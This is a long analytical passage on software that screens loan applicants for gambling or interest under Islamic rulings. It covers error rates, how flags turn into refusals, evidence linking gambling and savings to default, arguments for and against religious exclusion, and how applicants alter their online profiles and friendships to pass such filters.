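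If the lender in the earlier example flagged anyone whose posts or bank records suggested gambling, and the two kinds of error were independent, it would wrongly flag about 2,160 of the 9,700 non-gamblers. Even if it also caught all 300 gamblers, only 12% of the people it flagged would be gamblers.

In practice, errors would cluster on the same people. The supporter probably has several photographs of himself in the sponsored shirt, and software that misreads one will tend to misread the others. If 1,000 people have 200 harmless posts each, one error per thousand posts produces 200 false flags. Independent errors would affect about 180 people, but errors in groups of ten, each group on one person, would affect only 20, or 2%.

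That is better for most applicants but worse for those 20. Ten flags look like strong evidence, although they all come from the same misunderstanding. A lender might try to avoid mistakes by ignoring anyone with a single flag. This cuts the share of people wrongly flagged from 18% to under 2% when errors are independent, but it clears no one when they come in groups of ten. Running the same software again would not help either, and another lender using it would probably make the same mistake about the same person.

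Errors can also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that a tenth of applicants write in a dialect the software handles poorly, and that it wrongly flags 0.55% of their posts and 0.05% of other people's. The average is still 0.1%. Over 200 posts, about 67% of the dialect writers would get at least one false flag, compared with under 10% of the others. A lender that knew only the average would not know about this difference.

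### Why the true error rate is hard to measure

To count false positives, a tester needs to know whether each person should be flagged. That depends partly on facts, such as whether a payment was a bet, and partly on religious rulings, about which scholars disagree.

Suppose a filter reads every statement correctly and flags 100 people for interest on savings they gave a bank to invest. Its precision is 100% under the Fiqh Academy's resolution but could be zero under the 2002 al-Azhar opinion. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher also names the ruling.

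Even people who have agreed on the definitions label some cases differently. Zaghouani and colleagues trained their annotators with a shared manual, and about 11% of the texts still needed discussion or a decision by a team leader. Scholars from rival traditions would start with much less in common. A majority vote among them would give the tester one label per case, but the tester would then count a filter as wrong for following a recognised minority opinion.

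Another shortcut is to let experts define the outcome. *Innovative Credit Risk Assessment* (Alamsyah, Hafidh and Mulya, 2025) used LinkedIn profiles to classify young Indonesians as good or bad credit risks, with thresholds based on expert judgement. As with the UK models trained on a lender's past decisions, a good result would show only that the model's output matches the judgement of the people who set the labels.

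A proper test of a religious filter would start with a random sample of real applicants who had agreed to take part. The Gambling Commission's sample would be unsuitable because it deliberately included extra gamblers, which would make the filter's precision look too high. The testers would also have to investigate people the filter didn't flag, to find the gamblers it missed. They would have to establish who gambles without relying on the filter's own evidence, perhaps through interviews and records from betting companies. The lender should not see the answers, because someone who wants a loan has a reason to deny gambling.

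Scholars from more than one tradition would then label the established facts separately, without seeing the filter's output. The testers could report precision under each ruling and list the cases where the scholars disagreed. They would count errors per person as well as per post, and break down the results by language and dialect.

The sample would have to be large. If 3% of applicants gamble, a test on 1,000 people would include only about 30 gamblers. If the filter caught 27 of them, its measured catch rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Testing 10,000 people would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but if one applicant in ten spoke a particular dialect, the sample would still include only about 30 gamblers who spoke it.

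## From flag to refusal: how the decision is made and who is turned away

The lender decides what effect a flag has. It can refuse every flagged applicant (a veto), take points off the applicant's credit score (a deduction), or pass the application to an employee or steer the applicant towards a different product (a referral). SocialCredit+ would use a deduction, counting the flag as one factor in the score.

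### Veto, deduction and referral

Suppose a lender accepts anyone who scores at least 600, and a flag lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. The table shows what happens to four flagged applicants.

| Score before the flag | Veto | Deduction | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 | Refused | Refused (540) | Refused |
| 620 | Refused | Refused (570) | Reviewed |
| 660 | Refused | Accepted (610) | Reviewed |
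| 780 | Refused | Accepted (730) | Reviewed |

Suppose a lender requires a score of at least 600 and deducts 50 points from flagged applicants. Of 100 flagged applicants, 30 score under 600 before the deduction, 20 score from 600 to 649, and 50 score higher. Only the 20 who score from 600 to 649 lose the loan because of the deduction. If the flag were a veto instead, the 50 higher scorers would lose it too, for a total of 70.

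Those 20 only just qualified, often because they have a short credit history or little money to spare. A cleaner who scores 620 would lose her loan over a bet, but a surgeon who scores 780 would keep his after an equally forbidden one. If the lender also sets its prices by score, the surgeon might pay slightly more.

Repeated deductions can also add up to a refusal the lender did not intend. If software misreads ten photographs of a football supporter in a shirt with a sponsor's logo, and the lender deducts 50 points for each, he loses 500 points. To prevent this, the lender would need to cap the total deduction.

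Some lenders offer a smaller loan instead of refusing. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) spent nine months studying credit scoring in Nairobi for *Risk, Data, Alignment*. One startup there, Moonshot, had stopped sorting applicants into those who would default and those who wouldn't. If two people could each afford to repay 20,000 shillings but one had a worrying record, Moonshot gave that person a smaller limit and raised it later if they behaved well. This suits small, repeated loans better than it would suit Yusuf, who needs the full price of a van.

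A referral gives Yusuf a chance to explain that the roulette table was at a charity evening, but he has to discuss his religious conduct with a stranger to get a van. Referrals also take staff time. The filter in the earlier example flagged 755 of 10,000 applicants, and reviewing them at twenty minutes each would take about 250 hours. Unless the reviewer has the authority to clear a flag and some guidance on whose ruling applies, the referral only delays the refusal.

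Lenders can avoid some of this by referring applicants to another product. A lender worried about how a flagged applicant would spend cash could offer a murabaha sale, in which the money goes to the seller.

### Religious reasons and credit reasons

In an ordinary scorecard, points stand for the odds of default, so the 50 points can be converted into a difference in default risk. Suppose every extra 50 points halve those odds, and someone who scores 600 has a one-in-seven chance of defaulting, the break-even point in the earlier example. The odds of default are then 1 to 6 at 600 and 1 to 12 at 650, so the chance of default falls from 14.3% to 7.7%.

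A lender that takes 50 points off a flagged applicant's score of 650 is therefore assuming that his default risk is 14.3% instead of 7.7%. It can check this assumption by comparing flagged borrowers at 650 with unflagged borrowers at 600. If the flagged borrowers default less often, the deduction is too big. To justify a veto on credit grounds, the lender would have to show that even a flagged applicant at 780 is too risky.

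Mwesigwa and colleagues describe how new lenders, which have no loan records to check, start with scorecards based on experienced staff's hunches. One consultant called this "expert guesswork". It seems reasonable if the lender replaces the guesses as results come in. But a lender that deducts points because gambling is a sin would have no reason to revise the deduction, since no repayment record could show that gambling is permitted.

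One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the lender would keep the deduction if flagged borrowers repaid as well as everyone else. If it would, its reason is religious. That reason may be sincere, but calling the result a credit score would mislead the applicant.

### Gambling as a credit signal

Good evidence links heavy gambling to financial trouble. In *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues (2021) studied a random sample of 102,195 customers of Lloyds, the UK's largest retail bank. They calculated the share of each month's spending that went on electronic gambling and compared it with outcomes the following month, adjusting for age, gender and income. When the share was ten percentage points higher, the rate of payday loans was 51.5% higher and the rate of missed mortgage payments was 97.5% higher.

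These are large relative differences in fairly rare events. About 0.97% of customers who spent nothing on gambling had a payday loan, compared with 1.47% of those who spent a tenth of their money on it, so more than 98% of these heavy gamblers had no payday loan.

Most gamblers also bet far less than that. In 2018, 43% of the sample gambled electronically at least once, and the median gambler spent £125 over the year, or about 0.5% of monthly spending. If the relationship is a straight line, gambling at that level raises the rate of payday loans from 0.97% to just under 1%. In fact, many of the associations were notably stronger above about 3.6% of spending, which is £65 a month for someone who spends £1,800.

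Muggleton and colleagues do not claim that gambling caused the missed payments. People who are already struggling might gamble more, or something else might cause both. A lender that only wants to predict default does not need to know the cause. But it does need to know how much gambling data adds to the credit scores and records of earlier missed payments it already has, and the researchers did not control for those.

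Salad Money, a UK lender that relies on bank transactions to assess applicants, reports in *Irresponsible lenders fuelling jump in harmful gambling* that it rejects the same proportion of applicants because of gambling whether their credit ratings are very good or poor. This suggests that ordinary credit ratings miss gambling. It doesn't show that the gamblers with very good ratings would have defaulted, because Salad Money didn't lend to them. The company also has a commercial interest in promoting its method.

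American data are better evidence of cause and effect, because states legalised mobile sports betting at different times. *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compares counties in states that legalised it with counties at least sixty miles from any legal state. After legalisation, the share of people with a debt at least ninety days overdue rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. Only about 3% of the population took up betting, so if they accounted for the whole increase, their delinquency rate rose by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling. That assumption is doubtful, since existing bettors may also have bet more. People under 40 accounted for the increase.

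*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* also uses the staggered legalisation. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points when a state allowed any legal sports betting, and by about 12 points when a state that already had betting shops and casinos allowed online betting. The larger figure is hard to believe, because if only 3% of people took up betting, each of them would have to lose 400 points on average, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Either many more people were betting or the estimate is too high, though both studies find effects in the same direction.

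Kenya's Hustler Fund provides limited evidence of what can happen when a lender ignores gambling. The state scheme, which began lending in November 2022, ignored applicants' betting and account turnover so that it could reach people whom other lenders refused. An engineer at a telecoms company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the fund's repayment rate was well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. But the fund also didn't report defaulters to credit bureaus, and many borrowers may have seen the money as a political gift, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to betting.

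The same fieldwork gives reason not to trust moral intuition about borrowers. Several practitioners had seen cases where savers were not safer borrowers or bettors were not riskier ones. Moonshot's first model favoured people with a lot of money passing through their accounts. Only about 20% of its loans were repaid, apparently because busy borrowers with five or six lenders didn't much mind a small penalty.

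### How much gambling is too much

A lender with credit reasons will usually care about the amount. Salad Money's *Using financial data to understand patterns of problem gambling* gives the monthly gambling of its applicants over the three months before they applied:

| Gambling per month | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Up to £100 | 33% |
| £100–£500 | 10% |
| £500–£1,000 | 4% |
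| Over £1,000 | 8% |

A lender that refused everyone who gambled would turn away about 55% of these people, while one that set the threshold at £500 would turn away 12%. Most of the people refused only under the stricter rule spend less than £100 a month.

Lenders' thresholds vary. IBTimes UK's *UK financial institutions may unknowingly fuel gambling with risky £174 million loan* reports that the lender Abound's gambling rules exclude about 29% of applicants, including anyone whose gambling deposits exceed their income in any month. Focus Gaming News' *Absa Group to factor gambling spend into lending risk assessments* reports that the South African bank Absa also plans to consider gambling when it lends, but doesn't intend to penalise casual gamblers.

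A lender could also do without a flag and treat gambling as an expense. Suppose Yusuf takes home £1,800 a month, spends £1,300 on rent and other bills, and bets £100. He has £400 left, which covers a £200 instalment on the van. If he bet £400, he would have £100 left and couldn't afford the instalment. The lender would reach the same decision if he spent the £400 on concert tickets, and it would not need to decide whether a raffle is maysir.

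### Interest as a credit signal

A flag for earning interest is much harder to defend on credit grounds, because people who earn interest usually have savings, which lenders have long counted in a borrower's favour. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Technical Appendix* (2025), from the American research organisation FinRegLab, lists savings under "capital", one of the "5 Cs of credit" that lenders traditionally consider. In a separate study of small businesses, FinRegLab found that account deposits and balances were generally the strongest predictors of default among the cash-flow variables it used.

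*Looking at credit scores only tells part of the story*, an analysis by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), compared people with similar credit scores. It counted someone as having high savings if they had at least $3,000 in the bank or could cover three months of expenses without their household's main income. The table shows how many people fell at least ninety days behind on a debt in the next two years.

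| Credit score | High savings | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Under 620 | 21% | 41% |
| 620–659 | 9% | 33% |
| 660–719 | 4% | 13% |

With credit scores held constant, people with high savings were almost 70% less likely to fall seriously behind. The sample was small, with only about 36 high savers in the middle row, and the true figure could be as low as about 45%. People reported their own savings, and the survey didn't ask whether the money earned interest.

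Even so, the gap is big enough to matter. If falling seriously behind counts as a default, the lender that earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £6,000 on a default would make £37,000 on a hundred loans to the savers in the middle row (91 × £1,000 − 9 × £6,000). It would lose £131,000 on a hundred loans to the others. If the savers kept their money in ordinary savings accounts, a veto on interest would turn away the profitable group and leave the lender with the unprofitable one.

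Interest is only a rough guide to savings. At 1%, Amina's £18 of interest would mean an average balance of £1,800, which is less than a month's pay. A devout customer with £10,000 in an account that pays no interest has much more saved. A lender that cares about savings should look at the balance.

Paying interest can be a good or a bad sign. Muggleton and colleagues treat an unplanned overdraft as a sign of distress, and overdrafts commonly carry interest. But a family that has paid mortgage interest every month for ten years has shown that it repays its debts. A filter that puts savings interest, overdraft charges and mortgage payments under one riba flag would mix good signs with bad ones, and no single deduction could be right for all of them.

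### Who is likely to be refused

Non-Muslims are the most obvious group to be turned away. They have no religious reason to avoid interest, and many see nothing wrong with gambling. Suppose 1,000 non-Muslims and 1,000 Muslims apply to an Islamic bank, and 43% of the non-Muslims have gambled, as in the Lloyds sample, compared with 10% of the Muslims. If all the applicants are otherwise acceptable, rejecting everyone who has gambled leaves 570 non-Muslims and 900 Muslims, so the non-Muslims' acceptance rate is 0.63 times the Muslims'.

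The bank could produce this result without asking about religion. *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* found that ordinary spending records predicted personal characteristics, such as gender and disability, with very high accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) examined 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe. A standard model that excluded sensitive characteristics still gave a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group a ratio of only 0.67.

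Alcarva raised the ratio to 0.85, with little loss of accuracy, by giving some past cases more weight when training the model. This worked because the model had learned a pattern it mostly didn't need. The same method wouldn't work with a religious veto, because the rule itself creates the gap between the bank's Muslim and non-Muslim applicants.

A filter built on the majority view would also disadvantage Muslims who follow another reading. It would flag savers who rely on the 2002 al-Azhar opinion and families who took ordinary mortgages under the European Council's 1999 fatwa.

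Other people had no Islamic bank to use. According to the State Bank of Pakistan, Islamic banks and branches held 0.5% of the country's banking assets in 2003 and 4.9% in 2008, while the number of branches grew from 17 to 514. Nearly all the customers these banks sought must have come from conventional banks, where anyone with savings would probably have earned interest. If the new banks had rejected people for earning interest, they would have turned away many who were leaving conventional banks for religious reasons.

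Refusal is arguably worst for devout Muslims. A non-Muslim rejected by an Islamic bank can try an ordinary lender, but a Muslim who won't pay interest may have nowhere else to go, even if the bank's only objection was to an interest-bearing savings account she has since closed.

Anyone the software has flagged by mistake faces the same outcomes, and so might people with no online profile to examine.

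### The case for religious exclusion

Some believers would defend a filter on people even if it did not help predict default, on the grounds that the bank is using savers' money. BankIslami's *Products Toolkit 2026* (2026) explains that savers at this Pakistani bank are investors whose money the bank manages, giving them a chance to earn "halal profit". Such a saver could say that she is a partner in what the bank does, and so has more right to object to its customers than someone who has merely lent a bank money. Islamic law lets investors in a mudaraba restrict how the manager uses their capital. Believers could therefore argue that the bank should not overrule savers who don't want their money to help a man who spends his wages at the casino.

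Defenders can also cite the Qur'an, which tells believers to help one another in goodness and not in sin (5:2). If a bank buys a car for a gambler and lets him pay over five years, he has more cash this month and may well bet it. On this view, the financing can be wrong even though the car is lawful.

The institution's own freedom also matters, since religious communities commonly decide who may join them and what they expect of members. A mutual fund set up by a mosque with its congregation's money might reasonably want to lend to people who are trying to live by the same rules. If it were forced to ignore borrowers' conduct, its members would see it as an ordinary lender with unusual contracts rather than a religious institution.

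A more practical argument is that refusal can protect the gambler. Heffron, of the UK charity Money and Mental Health, quotes someone with experience of gambling harm who wanted the bank to step in: "I would prefer that 'embarrassment' rather than lose my home."

### Replies to the case

Justifying the filter by savers' wishes requires evidence of what savers want. BankIslami promises them halal profit, and whether a profit is halal depends on how the bank earned it, so profit from a properly conducted sale of a car to a gambler qualifies. Savers could ask the bank to refuse such buyers as well, but the bank would have to tell them that they would lose some of their share of the profit whenever the filter turned away a safe borrower.

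Malaysia's Shariah Advisory Council doesn't require Islamic institutions to find out whether a new depositor's money is halal. A bank that accepted a gambler's deposits without asking where the money came from, but refused to sell him a car because he gambles, would have trouble explaining why it treated the two transactions differently.

The verse about helping in sin is a serious objection to financing a casino, but it is less clear what it implies about a casino's customer who wants a car. Almost any sale leaves the buyer free to sin with his remaining money, and a Muslim grocer doesn't ask customers how they spend theirs. In a well-known hadith, Muhammad bought food on credit from a Jewish merchant in Medina and left his armour as security, although the Qur'an criticises some Jews for taking riba (4:161). Jurists have used the story to show that a Muslim may deal with people who don't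 keep Islamic law. The parallel is imperfect because Muhammad was the one buying on credit, but the story makes a general duty to avoid such people hard to defend.

Scholars who advise customers also seem to look at the institution and the contract. When someone asked whether he could buy a vehicle in instalments from Meezan Bank, Yaqoob, a mufti at a Pakistani seminary, replied that he could because qualified muftis supervise the bank. Yaqoob addressed only the customer's side of the deal, but he placed responsibility for compliance on the bank.

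The religious freedom argument is much stronger for the mosque's fund than for a large bank. The fund's members know each other and have agreed to its rules, and an outsider who can't borrow from it loses little. A bank that advertises to everyone and takes their deposits has a weaker claim to be a community of believers. Applicants also have religious freedom, including the freedom to follow a different school. Whether the law permits either institution to exclude people is a separate question.

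As for protection, the person Heffron quotes was talking about heavy gambling and the threat of losing a home. That supports limits on lending to people who can't afford their betting, but it doesn't justify refusing someone who bought a £2 raffle ticket.

The case for exclusion is plausible for a small lender whose members knowingly chose it. For a bank that serves the public, the case depends on whether the bank's scholars can establish a religious duty, and on savers' preferences, which nobody seems to have measured.

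### What the Jordan experiment tested

The closest evidence on religious preferences concerns borrowers. Karlan, Osman and Shammout's *Increasing Financial Inclusion in the Muslim World* (2021) reports an experiment with Tamweelcom, a Jordanian lender that was about to open the country's first Sharia-compliant microcredit institution. J-PAL, a network of development economists, describes how the experiment worked in *Increasing Financial Inclusion among Religious Individuals in Jordan*.

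Between 2015 and 2017, marketers approached 6,037 people in the six largest cities and gave each person one of eight sales pitches, chosen at random. Some heard about a conventional loan, in which Tamweelcom handed over cash. Others heard about a compliant loan, in which Tamweelcom paid the shop directly for a household item and charged a fee instead of interest. The basic versions cost the same, 1.9% a month for up to 20 months.

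About 18% applied for the conventional loan and 22% for the compliant one. Karlan and colleagues estimate that a 10% cut in interest rates would have raised applications by the same amount. When the monthly fee rose by 0.1 percentage points, demand for the compliant loan fell by 7.5 points among less religious people and by 3.5 points among religious people, whom the researchers identified by how much religious television they watched.

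Some of the pitches added that a government-appointed Sharia board, a local religious leader or a bank's Sharia board had approved the loan. None of these endorsements made a difference. According to J-PAL, the researchers suggested that Islamic microcredit was so new in Jordan that people assumed any such loan was legitimate. Certification might matter more in a market with several rival Islamic lenders.

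The experiment tested demand for a product, and its results show that a lender can attract religious customers just by changing the contract. Nobody checked whether applicants gambled or had savings accounts, so the results don't show how borrowers or savers would react if a lender did. A filter on past interest would have defeated the purpose, because anyone in Jordan who had previously taken a microloan had used a conventional lender.

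A bank should be cautious about relying on surveys of its savers. Karlan and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for declining each type of loan and estimated that surveys overstate the importance of religious objections to conventional credit by a third. Savers who tell an interviewer that they want gamblers excluded might similarly care less when it reduces their profit. A bank could test this by offering two savings accounts, one of which funds only screened borrowers and pays slightly less.

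### Screening the purchase

Tamweelcom's compliant loan also shows how a lender can control the use of its money. Tamweelcom paid the shop, so the borrower couldn't gamble with the money. A lender can check such a purchase from an invoice, without reading anyone's posts or two years of their bank statements.

Meezan Bank works in much the same way. On its *Apni Bike form*, the customer asks to buy a specific motorbike from the bank in instalments and agrees to credit checks. For houses, the bank and the customer buy the property together as co-owners. The bank's eligibility rules for leasing a car are financial. Salaried applicants need take-home pay of more than twice the monthly rental, their total loan payments normally can't exceed 40% of that pay, and they can't have any overdue debts.

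Ordinary regulators restrict the use of funds too. The State Bank of Pakistan's *Housing Finance Prudential Regulations-2026* (2026) allows banks to give housing finance only for listed purposes, such as buying a house or flat. A religious bank that limits what it will finance is therefore following a normal lending practice.

The weakness of a purchase filter is that money is interchangeable. If Tamweelcom buys a fridge for a man who had already saved up for one, he can gamble with his savings. The filter can't prevent that, so it won't satisfy someone who believes the bank must not help a gambler at all, but the bank can still truthfully tell its savers that their money bought a fridge.

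The purchase filter can still fail if a shop issues a false invoice or a buyer resells the fridge for cash the same day. But the bank can check these facts about the transaction it is financing without investigating the buyer's private life. Yusuf can't change his past, whereas a customer who is refused financing for something like a slot machine can come back and ask for something else.

### Filters that customers set for themselves

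Software that recognises gambling or interest can also help the customer. Many UK banks offer a gambling block, which stops betting payments from an account at the holder's request. *Does gambling affect your credit score*, a help page from the credit-report company checkmyfile, says that these blocks don't appear on the credit reports other lenders see. It also describes a stronger measure, a note of up to 200 words that people can add to their credit reports to ask lenders not to lend them any more money.

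Errors are less serious with this kind of filter. If a block stops a nurse from paying for her room at a casino hotel, she can use another card or switch the block off, although most banks impose a waiting period before it ends to prevent impulsive betting. She doesn't lose a loan, and no lender concludes that she gambles.

The customer can also choose the ruling. Amina could ask her bank to tell her each month how much interest she has received, so she can give it away. A follower of al-Azhar could leave out savings interest and ask for a warning only before he pays interest on an overdraft. Someone who thinks raffles are harmless could allow them. The bank would need to offer these options, but it wouldn't have to apply one reading to everybody.

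These tools depend on what banks choose to build. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank acted reasonably in response to request for help with gambling addiction* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer who asked his bank to stop him from ordering new debit cards because he was using them to gamble. The bank's systems couldn't do this, so he moved to a bank whose systems could, and complained about the first. The scheme found that the first bank had acted reasonably. Banks in New Zealand generally have no duty to prevent customers from making unwise decisions, but they must respond reasonably when a vulnerable customer asks for help.

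Blocks can also fail, as the Chase customer found when a gambling-linked website registered as a seller of digital goods. They only help people who want them, so a bank that wants to avoid gamblers entirely will get little from them. Such a bank could still offer the block to an applicant whose betting makes a loan unaffordable, then reconsider the application after a few months of statements.

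## How people change their online lives to pass

Applicants who suspect that a lender will read their posts and bank statements can change them before they apply. Researchers call this strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model as a game with two moves. The lender first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on what it can see. Each applicant then decides whether changing what the lender sees is worth the effort or expense.

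The model counts acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1. A person with a record x that the rule rejects looks for the cheapest record y that it accepts, and switches if

c(x, y) < 2

where c is the cost of the change and 2 is the gain from moving from −1 to +1. In money, people make the change if it costs them less than approval is worth.

Two hypothetical applicants, Tariq and Nadia, each value approval at £600. Tariq bets most weekends, and one public photograph shows him at a roulette table. Deleting it would take a minute of his time, worth, say, £1, so he deletes it. Nadia has never gambled, but she is a caterer, and her page is full of pictures of food she served at casino-themed parties. She expects to lose £900 in orders if she removes them, so she leaves them up. (On the model's scale, where £600 is 2, the costs are 0.003 and 3.) The filter then accepts Tariq and refuses Nadia, even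 though he is the only one who gambles.

Hardt and colleagues show that when the cost of changing takes certain forms, a lender can anticipate these changes and design a rule that is nearly as accurate as possible. This result doesn't hold if changing is easier for some groups than for others. In Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's model in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), the lender's best single rule wrongly accepts some people who can change easily and wrongly excludes some who can't. Subsidising the second group doesn't always help, because the lender adjusts its rule in response, and in some cases only the lender gains. Nadia's £900 is an example of what *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls social burden, the cost that people who deserve acceptance have to bear to get it.

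### Changed conduct and changed appearance

Tariq could have stopped betting instead. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish effort that improves the thing being measured, such as studying, from effort that improves only the measurement, such as cheating. They show that no scoring rule can encourage the first kind if people can get a better score by shifting the same effort to the second. Giving up a weekend habit takes months, so a filter based on photographs gives Tariq almost no reason to stop betting.

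Bank statements are harder to tidy up. To hide his bets, Tariq would have to use cash or an account he doesn't disclose, and he might find it easier to stop. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) argues formally that a rule based on signs of a behaviour can still encourage real improvement if changing the behaviour is easier than faking the signs. A lender that reads six months of statements might therefore get some applicants to stop betting for that long, though they could start again once they have the van.

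The filter becomes less informative when people edit their pages to pass it. In the earlier example, it flagged 755 of 10,000 applicants, of whom 270 gambled. If 180 of those gamblers delete the evidence first, and the non-gamblers change nothing because they don't realise their pages look suspicious, only 90 of the remaining 575 flags are correct. Precision falls from 36% to 16%. Passing the filter also becomes weaker evidence that someone doesn't gamble, because the share of gamblers among unflagged applicants rises from 0.3% to 2.2%, not far below the 3% among all applicants.

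The problem gets worse as the lender relies more on the data. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write what the decision-maker sees as

x = η + mβγ

Here η is how the person would naturally behave, β is the weight the decision-maker gives to the data, γ is the person's ability to game the data, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. If β is zero, nobody has a reason to pretend. As β rises, differences in x increasingly reflect who is good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise giving the data less weight than seems justified. In their example, a decision-maker who keeps updating the rule ends up with a weight of 0.7. Committing to 0.6 would work better, even though the data people then produce would justify 0.75. By the same reasoning, a veto gives people more reason to delete things than a 50-point deduction does. But a bank with many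 competitors may not be able to hold the weight down in this way.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that gives some idea of the size of the effect. The researchers gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some digital lenders do. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income. Revealing the app's rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a model that allowed for how hard each behaviour is to change. However, the researchers were paying people to pretend, which probably removed any guilt about it.

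Lenders often respond by keeping their rules secret, which makes gaming harder. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that participants in Kenya who had only a vague view of the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But rules leak, and people can infer them from decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao (2025) describes a model in which applicants who can't see the current rule respond to past ones, and the decision-maker makes more mistakes than if it had published the rule.

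The rules of a religious filter are hardly secret, since anyone applying to an Islamic bank knows that gambling is forbidden. But applicants may not know whether a raffle ticket or a glass of wine would count against them, so cautious ones would probably delete more than they need to.

### Pressure on friendships

SocialCredit+ would also examine applicants' friend networks. In *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) modelled how people might respond to this kind of scoring. They assume that people tend to befriend others of similar creditworthiness, so a friend's record helps indicate the applicant's creditworthiness. In one of their examples, the lender gives the applicant's record a weight of 40% and each of her three friends' records 20%, so her friends' records together count for more than her own.

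Suppose she and two of the friends have records worth 10 points each, and the third friend's record is worth −10. Her score is 4 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 6. If she drops the third friend, the weights become 50%, 25% and 25%, and her score rises to 10, although her finances haven't changed.

People in the model care about both friendship and their scores, so they keep fewer friends and choose ones more like themselves. This can make scores more or less accurate, because each remaining friend is better evidence but there are fewer of them. If people care a great deal about their scores, their networks can shrink so much that the scores become less reliable. In another version of the model, people with poor credit avoid each other, because each such friendship strengthens the lender's belief that they are bad risks.

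Wei and colleagues also find benefits. Someone with no credit history but reliable friends could get a loan, and the threat of losing friends may push people to improve their finances. All of these findings come from a mathematical model, and the researchers did not observe anyone dropping a friend.

Lenders have used such data, though. Lenddo, which operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, scanned applicants' social media and email accounts with their consent. CNN reported in 2013 that the company marked people down for being Facebook friends with someone who was late repaying a Lenddo loan. Group lending also makes borrowers depend on one another, but the members usually choose each other and know what they are agreeing to. INFORMS's *No credit history*, a summary of the study, mentions a partial remedy of giving the applicant's own actions more weight than her friends'.

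A lender that scores applicants on their friends' missed payments is at least using information about repayment. A religious filter might instead mark down a convert to Islam because her relatives drink and post pictures from the racecourse. She could improve her score by unfriending her mother, but the Qur'an tells believers to be kind even to parents who press them to abandon the faith (31:15).

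### Applicants with no profile

People can also delete everything, and some never had a profile to delete. *Social Signals in Identity Verification*, a guide from SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, advises lenders that a "completely absent digital footprint should increase risk weight". SEON reasons that invented identities rarely have years of online history. This is a sensible fraud check, and SEON says the aim is not to analyse people's posts or opinions. It also warns that social data can produce false signals and discriminatory outcomes.

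A missing profile has no obvious connection with gambling. Some devout people avoid social media, and some scholars object to all photographs of people. A woman who posts nothing for religious reasons can't use her empty profile to prove that she doesn't gamble, although she can use a passport to prove that she exists.

In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) explain why a lender still has reason to be suspicious. American college applicants can often submit scores from either of two admissions tests. A college can't tell someone who took only one test from someone who took both and hid the bad result. To remove the incentive to hide results, the college must never treat an applicant better for submitting less. In one of the paper's examples, this means rejecting people who took only the second test and did well on it, although the college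 would have accepted them if nobody hid results.

The same reasoning applies to profiles. Suppose 50 applicants have flagged profiles and all deserve refusal. Another 400 have no profile, and 380 of them deserve approval. If the lender accepts people without profiles, the 50 can hide theirs and be approved along with the 20 unsuitable people who never had one, which makes 70 mistakes. If it refuses everyone without a profile, it correctly refuses those 70 but wrongly refuses 380. The first policy is much better, but the filter then catches nobody. In practice, some people would forget to hide their profiles, so the filter would catch a few, probably the least careful.

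### Self-censorship under observation

People may also stop posting things in the first place. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people hold back from lawful activity because they fear the consequences of being watched. Daoust Braun (2026) gives the example of a man who sometimes avoids commenting on friends' posts because he has heard about data scandals.

Festic, Buchi and colleagues tested whether reading about data collection makes people less comfortable online. Over six weeks, 827 people received 19 prompts and, at random, accounts of how organisations collect personal data. People felt less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing personal information when they had just read such an account. But those who read more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who read fewer. Some of the data collection was commercial, as it is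 in a loan application. Unlike loan applicants, however, the participants had nothing to lose, and the study measured only how comfortable they felt.

Karpa (2025) measured behaviour in a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. A reminder of government surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while a promise of privacy had no effect. Lenders could have a smaller effect, because an authoritarian government can do worse things than refuse a loan, or a larger one, because a lender who will read a person's posts next week is a more immediate concern than a general reminder. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) also found that the effects of corporate and government surveillance only partly overlap, so the three-point drop may not apply to lenders.

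These studies make it likely that a lender's filter would cause some self-censorship, but they don't show how much. Some of the lost posts could have helped people. The man who wrote "Four hundred days since my last bet" might delete the post, and a friend who is trying to stop gambling would never see it. Someone worried about her mortgage might not ask a scholar about it in a public forum.

### Scores and trust between people

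Scoring might also change how people treat each other. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first two, participants answered questions about their finances, social status and moral behaviour, then received a score of A, B or C. They were told the score was based on their answers, but it was assigned at random.

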